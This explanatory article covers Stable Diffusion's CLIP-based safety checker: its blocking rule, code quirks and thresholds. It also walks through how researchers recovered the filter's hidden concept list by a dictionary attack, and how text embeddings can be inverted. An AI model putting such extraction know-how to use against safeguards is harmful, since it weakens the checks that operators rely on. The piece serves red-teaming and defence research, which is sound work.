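# The Stable Diffusion safety checker: how its hidden CLIP concepts were recovered and what they revealed

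## What is the Stable Diffusion safety checker?

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates pictures from text descriptions. Stability AI and its partners released it to the public in August 2022 with an image filter called the safety checker (`StableDiffusionSafetyChecker` in the code). The filter compares each new picture with 17 stored concepts and replaces it with a black image if it is close enough to any of them. The release included the filter's code but not the wording of the concepts, which were stored only as long lists of numbers. Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered the wording within two months of the release and found that all 17 concepts were sexual (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

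### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. To train the model, its developers add random noise to real pictures and teach a neural network to predict the noise they added. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which saves a great deal of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called latent diffusion.

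*Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model's files, describes how the model makes a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into 77 lists of 768 numbers each. A random seed determines a starting 64-by-64 grid of noise. A network called a U-Net uses the grid and the encoded prompt to estimate how much of the grid is noise, and a second routine uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise. After about 50 rounds, a decoder expands the grid into a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

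The safety checker is a post-generation filter that runs after the decoder and before the user sees the image. It receives only the finished image, not the prompt, so an innocent prompt can produce a blocked image, and an explicit prompt gets through if its image doesn't trigger the filter. Developers can also intervene earlier. OpenAI screened prompts for its image generator, DALL·E, and Rando and colleagues think that removing sensitive images from the training data is likely to prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stable Diffusion's first version depended on some such check. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), the code change that accompanied the public release, includes a warning that the training set, LAION-5B, contains adult material and is unfit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms.

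### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

The checker uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, to recognise what is in a picture. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that defines an arrow in space. The version in the checker, ViT-L/14, produces embeddings of 768 numbers. Both encoders produce embeddings in the same space, so a program can measure how well a picture and a phrase match by comparing their arrows.

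The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. Take an invented example with two numbers per embedding instead of 768. A picture has the embedding (3, 4) and a phrase has the embedding (4, 3). The products sum to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both arrows have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A second phrase at (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0: the arrows stand at right angles and the phrase has nothing to do with the picture. Doubling the first phrase's vector to (8, 6) changes nothing, since only direction counts.

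These angles carry meaning only because of how OpenAI trained the encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They fed the pairs to the encoders in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the more than a billion wrong combinations. After training, a photograph of a dog lies closer to the words "a photo of a dog" than to the words for a cat.

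A phrase can therefore serve as an image detector. Ordinarily, a developer must gather labelled examples of the thing to be detected and train a classifier on them. With CLIP, the developer can instead encode the thing's name and measure how close each picture's encoding is to it. Radford and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best model chose the category name closest to each photograph and was right 76.2% of the time, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples. This was about as accurate as ResNet-50, an established network that had been trained on them.

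The safety checker uses the same method but adds a threshold for each of its 17 blocked concepts, a fixed similarity above which the concept counts as matched. The ImageNet test doesn't need thresholds because it always picks the most similar candidate name, whereas the safety checker has to allow for images that match none of its concepts.

The method's results depend heavily on the choice of words. Radford and colleagues found that a bare label can mislead the text encoder, since "boxer" might mean a dog or an athlete. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's account for general readers, reports that when the list of possible labels contained terms such as "criminal" and "animal" alongside racial categories, the model put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 0 to 20 under one of the offensive terms. Adding the label "child" to the list, with the same model and pictures, cut the figure to about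 8.7%. Predicting what a CLIP-based filter will catch therefore requires seeing its list, which the safety checker's makers withheld.

### The release in August 2022

In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August 2022, Stability AI offered the model only to researchers. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had led the work. Rombach's group had previously been the CompVis lab at Heidelberg University, and its code and model files still carried the CompVis name. Stability AI trained the model on its own computing cluster, and Hugging Face hosted the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. By then, more than 10,000 testers were producing 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it on their own computers, whereas DALL·E was available only through OpenAI's service.

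Stable Diffusion had no safety checker at this stage. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, a news report from 18 August 2022, reported that just over a thousand researchers had access to the model and that it lacked the filters DALL·E 2 used to block public figures and highly toxic content.

Rando and colleagues date the safety checker's addition to CompVis' code to three days before Stable Diffusion's public release. Patrick von Platen, one of the developers of Hugging Face's diffusers library, wrote the change, and Esser merged it into the main code in *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker' of*. The merged script shows signs of hurry, as it swapped the height and width of every picture that had passed through the checker, an error absent from the release version. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), the repository of the model about to be released,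 has held the checker's weights since 20 August. A separate repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), followed on 22 August but had no model card, the customary page describing a model and its limits, until 25 November.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, introduced the filter as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default" that was meant to remove outputs the user might not want. The company added that users could readily adjust the filter's parameters, and it invited suggestions for improving it. The licence published the same day lists eleven forbidden uses, including breaking the law, harming minors and defaming people, but it does not list adult sexual imagery. On this account, the checker was there to spare people images they had not asked for, and was much less clearly meant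 to stop people who wanted them.

### What the user saw

Diffusers, the software many people used to run the model, replaced a blocked picture with an entirely black one. It displayed a warning that "potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images" (NSFW stands for "not safe for work") and suggested trying again with a different prompt or seed. It also attached a true-or-false label to each picture. It did not report which concept had matched, although the checker computes a score for every concept.

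CompVis' own script ran the same check but, as Esser's release code shows, replaced each blocked image with a stock picture stored under the file name rick.jpeg.

The result could baffle users. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes asking for an illustration with dolphins for a blog post and getting a black square. Boykis had worked on content moderation and could read the code, but could offer only the general explanation that the picture's embedding must have been too close to one of the 17 concepts.

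### What the makers published and what they withheld

Anyone could download the whole working filter. Its code, about a hundred lines in the copy that Hugging Face (2023) maintains, defines 17 vectors for blocked concepts, 3 for concepts labeled "special care", and a threshold for each of the 20. The code fills these with placeholder values of 1, and the real values load from the weights file, which was also public. A user could therefore run the filter on any picture and see all 20 similarities and how far each was from its threshold.

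Each stored vector is the output of CLIP's text encoder for some phrase, and the makers deliberately published the vectors without the phrases. In a passage for the model card, natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, wrote that the concepts were "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, and described the thresholds as hand-engineered, one per concept. natolambert also described the filter as comparing the "class probability" of harmful concepts, which is slightly inaccurate because the code computes only cosine similarities, not probabilities. Rando and colleagues found no proper documentation and worked out the procedure from the code.

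### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter like this can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless image that it blocks, such as Boykis' dolphins. A false negative is an unsafe image that it lets through. Lowering the thresholds blocks more unsafe images but also more harmless ones.

Researchers summarise the balance with two ratios. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter flags. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 images are unsafe, and that a filter flags 80 images, of which 60 are unsafe. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. There are 20 false positives and 40 false negatives. The F1 score combines the two ratios in their harmonic mean:

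F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here comes to about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter cannot earn a high F1 by blocking everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by blocking only the single most blatant image. Plain accuracy is less informative. The filter in the example classifies 94% of the images correctly, but one that never blocked anything would manage 90%.

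Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how common unsafe images are in the test set. If the same filter checks 1,000 images of which only 10 are unsafe, it still catches 60% of the unsafe images (6) and wrongly flags about 2% of the harmless ones (now 22). Precision drops from 75% to about 21%, and F1 drops to about 0.32, although the filter has not changed. This makes it hard to directly compare scores from test sets with different proportions of unsafe images.

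All of these figures also depend on someone's decision about which images are unsafe. If the safety checker passes a picture of a bloody killing, that is a false negative under a standard that covers violence, but not under one that covers only sex.

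## How does the checker decide whether to block an image?

The safety checker blocks an image if its similarity to any of the 17 blocked concepts exceeds that concept's threshold. The three special-care concepts can make the test slightly stricter. The code for this decision is about thirty lines long, and an early copy of the file from Hugging Face's diffusers library has the same rule and constants as later versions.

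### From pixels to 768 numbers

CLIP accepts only small square images, so the checker tests a reduced copy. OpenAI's settings for ViT-L/14 shrink the image's shorter side to 224 pixels, then crop the image to a square around its centre. Stable Diffusion's standard output is already square, at 512 pixels a side, so the crop removes nothing, but the copy has fewer than a fifth as many pixels. If the image passes, the user receives the full-size original.

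The same step rescales each pixel's red, green and blue values, which start between 0 and 1. The routine subtracts a fixed mean from each value (0.481 for red) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.269 for red), so full red becomes about 1.93 and no red about −1.79. Rando and colleagues explain that this gives the pixel values a mean and variance similar to those of CLIP's training pictures.

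CLIP's vision encoder then divides the square into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, hence the "14" in ViT-L/14. It represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers and, in each of 24 layers, updates every vector using the others. The output is a single vector, also of 1,024 numbers, that summarizes the whole image. A final matrix multiplication, called the projection, converts this into a vector of 768 numbers in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text.

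The checker has no text encoder because its makers stored their phrases as embeddings. It scales the picture's embedding and the stored embeddings to length 1. The denominator in the cosine formula is then 1, so each similarity is a sum of 768 products.

### The rule

For each blocked concept, let s be the picture's similarity to the concept and t the concept's threshold. The margin is

m = round(s − t + a, 3),

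where round(…, 3) means rounding to three decimal places. The adjustment a is normally 0, and it is 0.01 if the picture has matched a special-care concept. The checker blocks the picture if any of the 17 margins is above 0.

The code sets a before it checks the blocked concepts. The value starts at 0 for each image, even within a batch, and the code computes a margin for each of the three special-care concepts in the same way. Once one of these margins is above 0, the code sets a to 0.01 for the rest of that image's check.

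In a hypothetical example, an image has a similarity of 0.185 to a blocked concept whose threshold is 0.19, and is well below the thresholds for the other 16. If it matches no special-care concept, its margin is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, and it passes. If it also has a similarity of 0.204 to a special-care concept whose threshold is 0.20, the margin for that concept is 0.004. Because this margin is positive, the adjustment a becomes 0.01. The margin for the blocked concept rises to 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the checker replaces the image with a black one.

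Rounding matters in a few very close cases. The table shows five possible results for a blocked concept with a threshold of 0.19.

| Similarity | Special-care match? | Before rounding | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | No | −0.005 | −0.005 | Passes |
| 0.185 | Yes | 0.005 | 0.005 | Blocked |
| 0.1904 | No | 0.0004 | 0.000 | Passes |
| 0.1904 | Yes | 0.0104 | 0.010 | Blocked |
| 0.1906 | No | 0.0006 | 0.001 | Blocked |

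With a threshold of 0.19, a similarity of 0.1904 does not count as a match, because the margin rounds to zero and the code requires a margin greater than zero. The effective threshold is therefore about 0.1905, or about 0.1805 after a special-care match.

The special-care adjustment can therefore change the outcome only for images within about 0.01 of a threshold. That band is narrow, but 0.01 is a quarter of the range the thresholds span. Rando and colleagues list the 17 thresholds to two decimal places, and they range from 0.18 to 0.22, with nine at 0.19.

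A special-care match alone does not block an image. A portrait of a child can match all three special-care concepts and still pass, because the final decision depends only on the 17 blocked concepts. Bumblebee, a library that reimplements the checker in the programming language Elixir, follows the same logic. It adds 0.01 to each of the 17 margins if any special-care concept matches, and then tests those margins.

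The checker blocks an image if any one of the 17 margins is above zero, and it does not add the margins together. An image with all 17 margins at −0.001 passes, while an image with one margin at 0.001 and the other 16 at −0.1 is blocked. Adding a concept to the list can therefore make the checker block more images, but it can never make the checker pass an image it already blocks.

### Quirks in the code and an error in the published pseudocode

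Some names in the code are misleading. The function `cosine_distance` returns cosine similarity. Cosine distance normally means 1 minus the similarity, so two vectors pointing the same way have a distance of 0. Anyone who took the name literally would conclude that the checker blocks the images furthest from its concepts. The thresholds are in variables whose names end in `weights`, although the code subtracts them and never multiplies by them. natolambert's text for the model card also calls them weights.

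Oddly, the 0.01 also carries over from one special-care concept to the next. Suppose the picture in the example, having matched its first special-care concept, has a similarity of 0.213 to the next one, whose threshold is 0.22. Its margin would be −0.007, a miss, but the 0.01 already in place raises it to 0.003, and the code records a second match. Had the code tested the two concepts in the opposite order, it would have recorded only one match. The order doesn't affect whether the picture passes, since further matches just set a to 0.01 again, and the function never returns its list of special-care matches to the user.

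After a special-care match, the code sets a to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it, which could cause trouble for a developer who wants a stricter filter. According to a comment in the code, the way to make the filter stricter is to raise the starting value of a, although this will block more harmless pictures. But if a developer started from 0.02, a special-care match would lower a to 0.01. The filter would then be more lenient with pictures resembling children than with all others, even though the special-care concepts are meant to make it stricter with them.

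The file that Hugging Face maintains also contains a second version of the test for ONNX, a format that lets a model run in different software. This version doesn't round the margins, because the two lines that would do so are only comments, which the program skips. A similarity of 0.1904 against a threshold of 0.19 therefore gives a margin of 0.0004, and the checker blacks out the picture. This version also scores all three special-care concepts at once, with *a* at 0, so nothing carries over from one to the next. Raising the starting value of *a* would affect only the special-care scores, because the formula for the blocked concepts leaves it out. Bumblebee doesn't round either. With the default settings, the versions can disagree only about a picture that is less than 0.0005 above one of the thresholds.

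The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper differs more seriously from the code. It sets the adjustment to 0 when an image matches a special-care concept and to 0.01 when it doesn't, while the code does the reverse. With the pseudocode's values in the code's formula, the example picture at 0.185 would pass if it resembled a child and fail if it did not. The pseudocode also compares the special-care similarities with the blocked concepts' thresholds, while the code gives the special-care concepts their own thresholds. And because the pseudocode resets the adjustment for every special-care concept, only the last of the three would count. These look like mistakes in writing up the algorithm, since the paper's main text correctly states that a special-care match lowers the thresholds and makes the filter more aggressive.

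### Why the thresholds are near 0.2

Cosine similarity can reach 1, but CLIP gives pictures and texts similarities in a much narrower range, so a threshold of 0.19 is more selective than it looks. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions. They never observed a negative similarity, and most values were between roughly 0 and 0.4. They multiplied the similarities by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1, and on that scale a threshold of 0.19 becomes 0.475.

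CLIP similarity is low even between a picture and its own caption. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports average CLIP scores of around 30 for four standard collections of captioned pictures, on a scale that multiplies the cosine by 100. The highest average was 30.48, for COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs. That is a cosine of about 0.30, or an angle of roughly 72 degrees.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives the CLIP similarity that several projects required before they kept a picture and its web caption as training data. LAION used 0.3 for its first large collection and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion. DataComp, a later project, kept the best-matching 30% of its pairs, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, but only 0.243 with ViT-L/14, the version in the safety checker. The checker's thresholds are a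 little below 0.243. Lower thresholds are reasonable for short phrases, because a phrase such as "a dog" covers only one thing in a picture, while a caption usually describes much of it.

Scores are this low because CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*, a modality being a type of data such as image or text. They encoded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions, scaled every embedding to length 1, and found that the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart. Each region was also narrow, with an average similarity of 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions. The similarity between a photograph and its own caption is only about 0.30, so CLIP typically places a photograph closer to an unrelated photograph than to its caption.

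These figures also allow an estimate of how an unrelated picture and text score. In a large group of vectors of length 1, the average similarity between two members is nearly equal to the squared length of the group's average vector. If u is the average image vector and v the average text vector, then |u|² is about 0.47, |v|² is about 0.51, and |u − v|² is 0.82², or about 0.67. Since

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 (u · v),

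u · v is about (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.67) / 2, or 0.15. This is the average similarity between a random photograph and a random caption. Unrelated pairs thus score about 0.15 and matching pairs about 0.30, and the checker's thresholds of 0.18 to 0.22 fall between them. The levels differ somewhat between versions of CLIP, as DataComp's two cut-offs show, so the estimate explains the general size of the thresholds but cannot establish whether 0.19 is better than 0.20.

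CLIP's training doesn't have to close the gap, because it only compares true captions with wrong ones, and lowering every similarity by the same amount would not change the result. The training also magnifies small differences, because CLIP multiplies each similarity by 100 (a "temperature" of 1/100). If the true caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.20, CLIP assigns the true one e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability. A difference of 0.01, the size of the special-care adjustment, corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

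Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the networks' state before training. The outputs of a network with random weights fall within a narrow cone; in one untrained image network, the average similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. When they initialised a network 25 times, each random start produced a different cone. In their account, CLIP's two encoders therefore start with different cones, and training keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that eliminated such causes and still ended with a gap. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, which pulls true pairs together and pushes wrong pairs apart, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the explanations and includes experiments in which no gap appeared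 when the embeddings had only a few dimensions. The thresholds make sense under any of these explanations, since CLIP has a gap in all of them.

The gap may also help explain why each concept needs its own threshold. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied several versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and Google's similar SigLIP models. They found that a single direction in the embedding space accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. This allows them to split the similarity of a picture x and a text t into two parts:

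similarity = (contribution of all other directions) + b(x) × b(t),

where b(x) and b(t) are the positions of the picture and the text along the gap direction. Images cluster around one value of b and texts around another. Multiplying the two average values gives a constant that is part of every score. With the averages from *Mind the Gap* it is about −0.17, so the gap lowers all the similarities together.

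But a text with an unusual b(t) scores higher or lower than it otherwise would on practically every picture. When Sharma and Saxena removed the effect of the images' average position in a set of classification tests, about 27% of the predictions changed and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. Offsets that can change so many classifications are large enough to matter for a filter whose thresholds differ by hundredths. If every phrase had the same threshold, the checker would be stricter about some phrases than others for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

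Setting a separate threshold for each concept cannot correct for differences between pictures. An unusual b(x) raises or lowers a picture's similarity to all 20 concepts by a similar amount. A shift common to all labels doesn't change how CLIP ranks them for a picture, but the safety checker compares each similarity with a fixed threshold, so the same shift could move a harmless picture over it.

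### Text vectors instead of labelled pictures

Leaving aside the rounding and the special-care adjustment, the test for one concept is

w · x − t > 0,

where x is the picture's embedding and w the stored text embedding, both of length 1. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models that a developer can train on CLIP embeddings, has the same form. The safety checker is in effect 17 linear classifiers side by side. What sets it apart is how its makers obtained w and t.

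To train a classifier, an algorithm adjusts w and t until the formula separates pictures labelled safe from those labelled unsafe as well as possible. The checker's makers instead got w by encoding a phrase and chose t by hand, so they didn't have to collect and label thousands of explicit pictures. The filter is also easy to extend, since adding a concept takes only a phrase and a threshold.

The drawback is that a phrase contains no information about the harmless pictures that the filter should let through. If a training set includes beach photographs labeled "safe", the algorithm can learn to give less weight to features that swimmers and nudes have in common. The text embedding of a sexual term has not been corrected in this way. Its position depends on the captions in CLIP's training data, which OpenAI collected for a general model, not a filter. The makers of the checker could raise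 or lower t to trade one kind of error for the other, but that would not change how much weight each feature gets.

Classifiers trained on labelled pictures have limits too. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) describes one called Q16, which learned from pictures that people had rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). It treats pictures like those with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. The rated pictures included little or no explicit nudity, and Q16 did poorly on such images, so Schramowski added NudeNet, a separate detector for sexually explicit content. Q16's coverage depends on which pictures its developers collected, while the safety checker's depends on which phrases its makers thought to include. Commenting on the code that applies the thresholds, Boykis concluded that content safety still depends heavily on human judgment, and expected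 the list of 17 concepts to eventually become very long.

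## How were the hidden concepts recovered?

Rando and colleagues recovered the concepts by guessing words from a long list, a method security researchers call a dictionary attack. They ran each English word through the text encoder that the checker's makers had used and compared the resulting embedding with the stored vectors. If it pointed in exactly the same direction as a stored vector, the word was one of the hidden concepts. The attack recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts and two of the three special-care concepts word for word, and produced close guesses for the remaining three concepts. Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner, Lennart Heim and Florian Tramèr published the work in October 2022 and presented it as a poster at a safety workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

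### Finding the encoder

The attack needs the same encoder that produced the stored vectors, because two encoders give the same word unrelated lists of numbers. The checker came with no documentation naming its encoder. Rando and colleagues identified it from unmerged code changes proposed for the diffusers library, which pointed to CLIP ViT-L/14, a model anyone could download from OpenAI.

They could probably have identified the encoder without that clue. OpenAI had released only a few versions of CLIP, and not all of them produce vectors of 768 numbers. They could have encoded an obvious candidate, such as "nude", with each version and compared the results with the stored vectors. A similarity of 1 would have confirmed both the encoder and the word.

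Later work identified encoders from much less information. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) studied document-search services that never show their vectors. They sent a query to the service, ran the same query through each encoder it might be using, and ruled out every candidate that returned a different set of documents. The method works only if the true encoder is among the candidates.

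### The search

Rando and colleagues guessed that the hidden concepts were short English phrases and started with single words. They combined five lists:

- the 10,000 most common English words
- two lists of obscene and offensive words
- the names of Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users
- names of body parts

For each word d on the combined list, they computed the text embedding f(d) and its similarity to each stored vector w:

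s = cos(f(d), w).

A similarity of 1 meant that d was the hidden concept. For a vector without an exact match, they logged the ten words with the highest similarities. The run took about a minute on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card that people could rent for less than a dollar.

An exact match is very strong evidence because all 768 numbers have to agree, up to a common scale and tiny rounding errors, which is very unlikely to happen by accident with two different phrases. Only the capitalisation remains uncertain, because CLIP converts text to lower case before encoding it.

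A list of single words could find at most 13 of the blocked concepts, because the other four are two-word phrases. The researchers had logged the individual words in "explicit content" and "naked breast" as high-scoring near misses, so they tried the phrases and got exact matches. They presumably found the special-care concepts "young girl" and "young child" in the same way.

### Three near misses and a forgotten settings file

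Rando and colleagues published their best guesses for the three remaining vectors. After the paper came out, someone told them that the full list was already public in plain text. It was in a settings file in the repository of a different image filter from LAION, the organisation that had assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. Nothing there identified it as the list used in Stable Diffusion. The list confirmed the concepts they had recovered and included the missing three.

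| Kind of concept | Best guess | Similarity to stored vector | Actual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | naked person | 0.93 | naked child |
| Blocked | nipples | 0.95 | visible nipples |
| Special-care | small girl | 0.94 | little girl |

Each guess has one of the two words right. The similarities are high even for CLIP's text embeddings, where two unrelated captions have an average similarity of about 0.51. A reader of the original paper could therefore trust the guesses to give the general subject, but not the exact words.

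The wrong word in the first row matters because "naked person" looks like one more synonym for nudity, while the real phrase shows that the makers included a blocked concept aimed specifically at sexualised images of children. Someone relying on the guess would have concluded that the filter dealt with children only through the special-care concepts.

The guess would also be a poor substitute in the filter itself. If a guessed vector has a similarity of 0.93 to the true one, then for any picture

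similarity to guess = 0.93 × (similarity to true concept) + 0.37 × r,

where r is the picture's similarity to the direction in which the guess departs from the true concept. Take a picture that sits exactly on this concept's threshold of 0.22. With r at 0 it scores 0.205 against the guess, and with r at 0.1 it scores 0.242. The difference is nearly as wide as the whole range of the checker's thresholds. Nobody needs the guess for this purpose, of course, because the true vector is in the weights file.

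The researchers searched for phrases by hand. A more systematic second round would probably have found all three phrases. Putting "naked" in front of each of the 10,000 common words would have taken about one more minute of computing, and "child" is surely one of those words. The same goes for "visible" and "little".

LAION's file lists five special concepts, but the checker stores three. The reason is unknown, though the file may reflect an earlier or later draft of the list.

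### What is on the list

The table sorts the 17 blocked concepts by type, with the thresholds that Rando and colleagues published.

| Type | Number | Examples | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General labels | 7 | sexual, nude, nsfw, 18+ | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Sexual acts | 2 | sex | 0.19 and 0.21 |
| Body parts | 4 | nipples, areola | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Two-word phrases | 4 | explicit content, naked breast | 0.19 to 0.22 |

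The list is quite repetitive. "Nude" and "naked" mean nearly the same thing and have the same threshold, 0.19, and "nipples" and "visible nipples" share a threshold of 0.21. Since one match is enough to block a picture, these near-synonyms give the filter several chances to catch the same kind of image but add little to the range of subjects it covers.

Some of the labels, such as "uncensored", "18+" and "nsfw", describe how people treat a picture rather than what it shows. Websites attach these words to many kinds of material. CLIP learned them from captions, so what they match depends on which pictures carried them on the internet. This makes them much less definite than labels that name a body part.

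"Sexual" has the lowest threshold, at 0.18, and "naked child" has the highest, at 0.22. The filter is not necessarily stricter about "sexual", because some phrases score higher than others with almost every picture. The special-care thresholds span a similar range: 0.19 for "little girl", 0.20 for "young girl" and 0.22 for "young child".

Knowing the words let Rando and colleagues interpret the filter's scores. They reported that two abstract images had matched "nude" and that one of them had also matched the name of a body part.

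### Why guessing worked

The attack takes its name from password cracking. A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. The hash is a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from the password. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes can't reverse the formula, but can apply it to a dictionary of likely passwords and look for matches. This works well on passwords like "sunshine" but poorly on twelve random characters.

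The checker's hidden concepts could be guessed, much like a weak password. CLIP's text encoder is public and always turns the same phrase into the same vector, so anyone could encode a phrase and compare the result with the checker's stored vectors. There were also few likely candidates, because a filter for explicit images would probably use ordinary words for explicit things. By comparison, twelve random keyboard characters can form about 5 × 10²³ passwords.

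The hidden concepts were in one respect easier to crack than hashed passwords, because CLIP gives similar phrases similar vectors. Hash functions are designed so that changing a single letter changes the output completely, which means an almost correct guess looks no better than an entirely wrong one. With CLIP, Rando and colleagues note, even when no single word is the answer, the search turns up related words that can guide the next guess.

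Suppose another filter hides the phrase "red bicycle" (the similarities here are invented). Testing single words gives similarities of 0.55 for "banana", 0.80 for "red" and 0.90 for "bicycle". The researcher then tries the two highest-scoring words together and gets 1. If the researcher had tried "red bike" first, a score of 0.97 would have shown that the answer was close. With a password hash, "red bike" would have revealed no more than "banana".

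Websites also have defences that the checker lacked. They add a different random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so a thief has to repeat the whole search for every user. They also use deliberately slow hash functions. With the checker, a researcher could encode each word once and test it against all 20 vectors, and a graphics card encodes thousands of words a minute.

The makers could not have solved the problem by storing hashes instead of embeddings. Hashes can only be used to check whether two inputs are identical, and the filter has to measure how close a picture is to a phrase. For the filter to work, the vector for "red bicycle" must lie near the vectors for pictures of red bicycles, and then it will usually lie near the vector for "red bike" too. Each vector therefore has to carry a good deal of its phrase's meaning.

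### When the method would fail

Longer phrases are the simplest obstacle. At 10,000 candidates a minute, searching every ordered pair of 10,000 words would take about a week on one graphics card, and searching every three-word sequence would take 190 years. Near misses greatly shorten the search, as the two-word concepts show, but they help less as phrases grow because each word contributes a smaller part of the vector.

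A program can also start from random text and improve it step by step, rather than trying whole phrases from a list. CLIP's weights are public, so the program can calculate which changes to the text should raise its similarity to the target vector. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tried this on 100 picture captions from COCO. With the ordinary ViT-L/14 encoder, the reconstructed texts reached an average similarity of 0.89 to the originals but contained only 34.4% of their words. Their word order was also mostly wrong, and they scored 8.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure that takes order into account. The researchers suggest that CLIP treats a text somewhat like a bag of words, recording the words themselves better than their order.

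A version of the encoder that Abad Rocamora and colleagues had trained to tolerate small spelling changes raised the similarity to 0.95 and the share of recovered words to 46.4%. More than half the words were still missing, although Rando's team had reached the same similarity with "nipples" for "visible nipples". A third of a caption's words may be enough to reveal its subject. If the makers of a filter had used full sentences as concepts, an outsider could probably have learned what the sentences were about, but not their exact wording.

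Other encoders have proved easier to invert. In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which trains one network to draft a text from its embedding and a second to correct the draft. After each correction, the program encodes the new draft and compares its embedding with the target. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report that the strongest version of the original system recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (tokens are words or pieces of words). They trained the method on newer encoders, using about 8.8 million short web passages, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces.

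The longest phrase in the safety checker has 16 characters, so these results suggest that length is a weak defence, though they don't carry over directly to CLIP. The encoders that Elaasar and Lopes tested are used for text search, whereas CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, which depends less on exact wording. Success also varied greatly between encoders under the same attack. For GTR-base, an older open model, the success rate for health-related instructions was only 14.8%.

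Averaging would have been a better defence against exact recovery. A developer can encode several phrases and store only the mean of their vectors. This is a normal way to use CLIP: for their ImageNet test, Radford and colleagues averaged 80 wordings of each label. If k phrases have vectors of length 1, and any two of them have a similarity of ρ, then the similarity of each phrase to the average is

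√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

If two phrases have a similarity of 0.8, each scores about 0.95 against their average. With ten such phrases, each scores about 0.91. None of the phrases scores 1, so a dictionary attack would never report a match. A researcher also couldn't tell from a score of 0.95 whether the vector was an average or the right phrase was missing from the list, as happened with "visible nipples". The subject would still be clear, because all the averaged phrases would score high.

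There is little evidence on averaged vectors. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that merges every four tokens into one vector and then adds random noise. Two attacks, both with access to the encoder, failed to recover meaningful words from the result. Because the system used both merging and noise, the experiment can't show how much protection the merging gave.

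A private text encoder would have stopped the dictionary attack, because outsiders could not have encoded the candidates. Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed six methods for recovering text from embeddings and found that each requires either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their vectors. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder of ViT-L/14 to read prompts, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues note, so its users already had the encoder needed for the attack on their computers.

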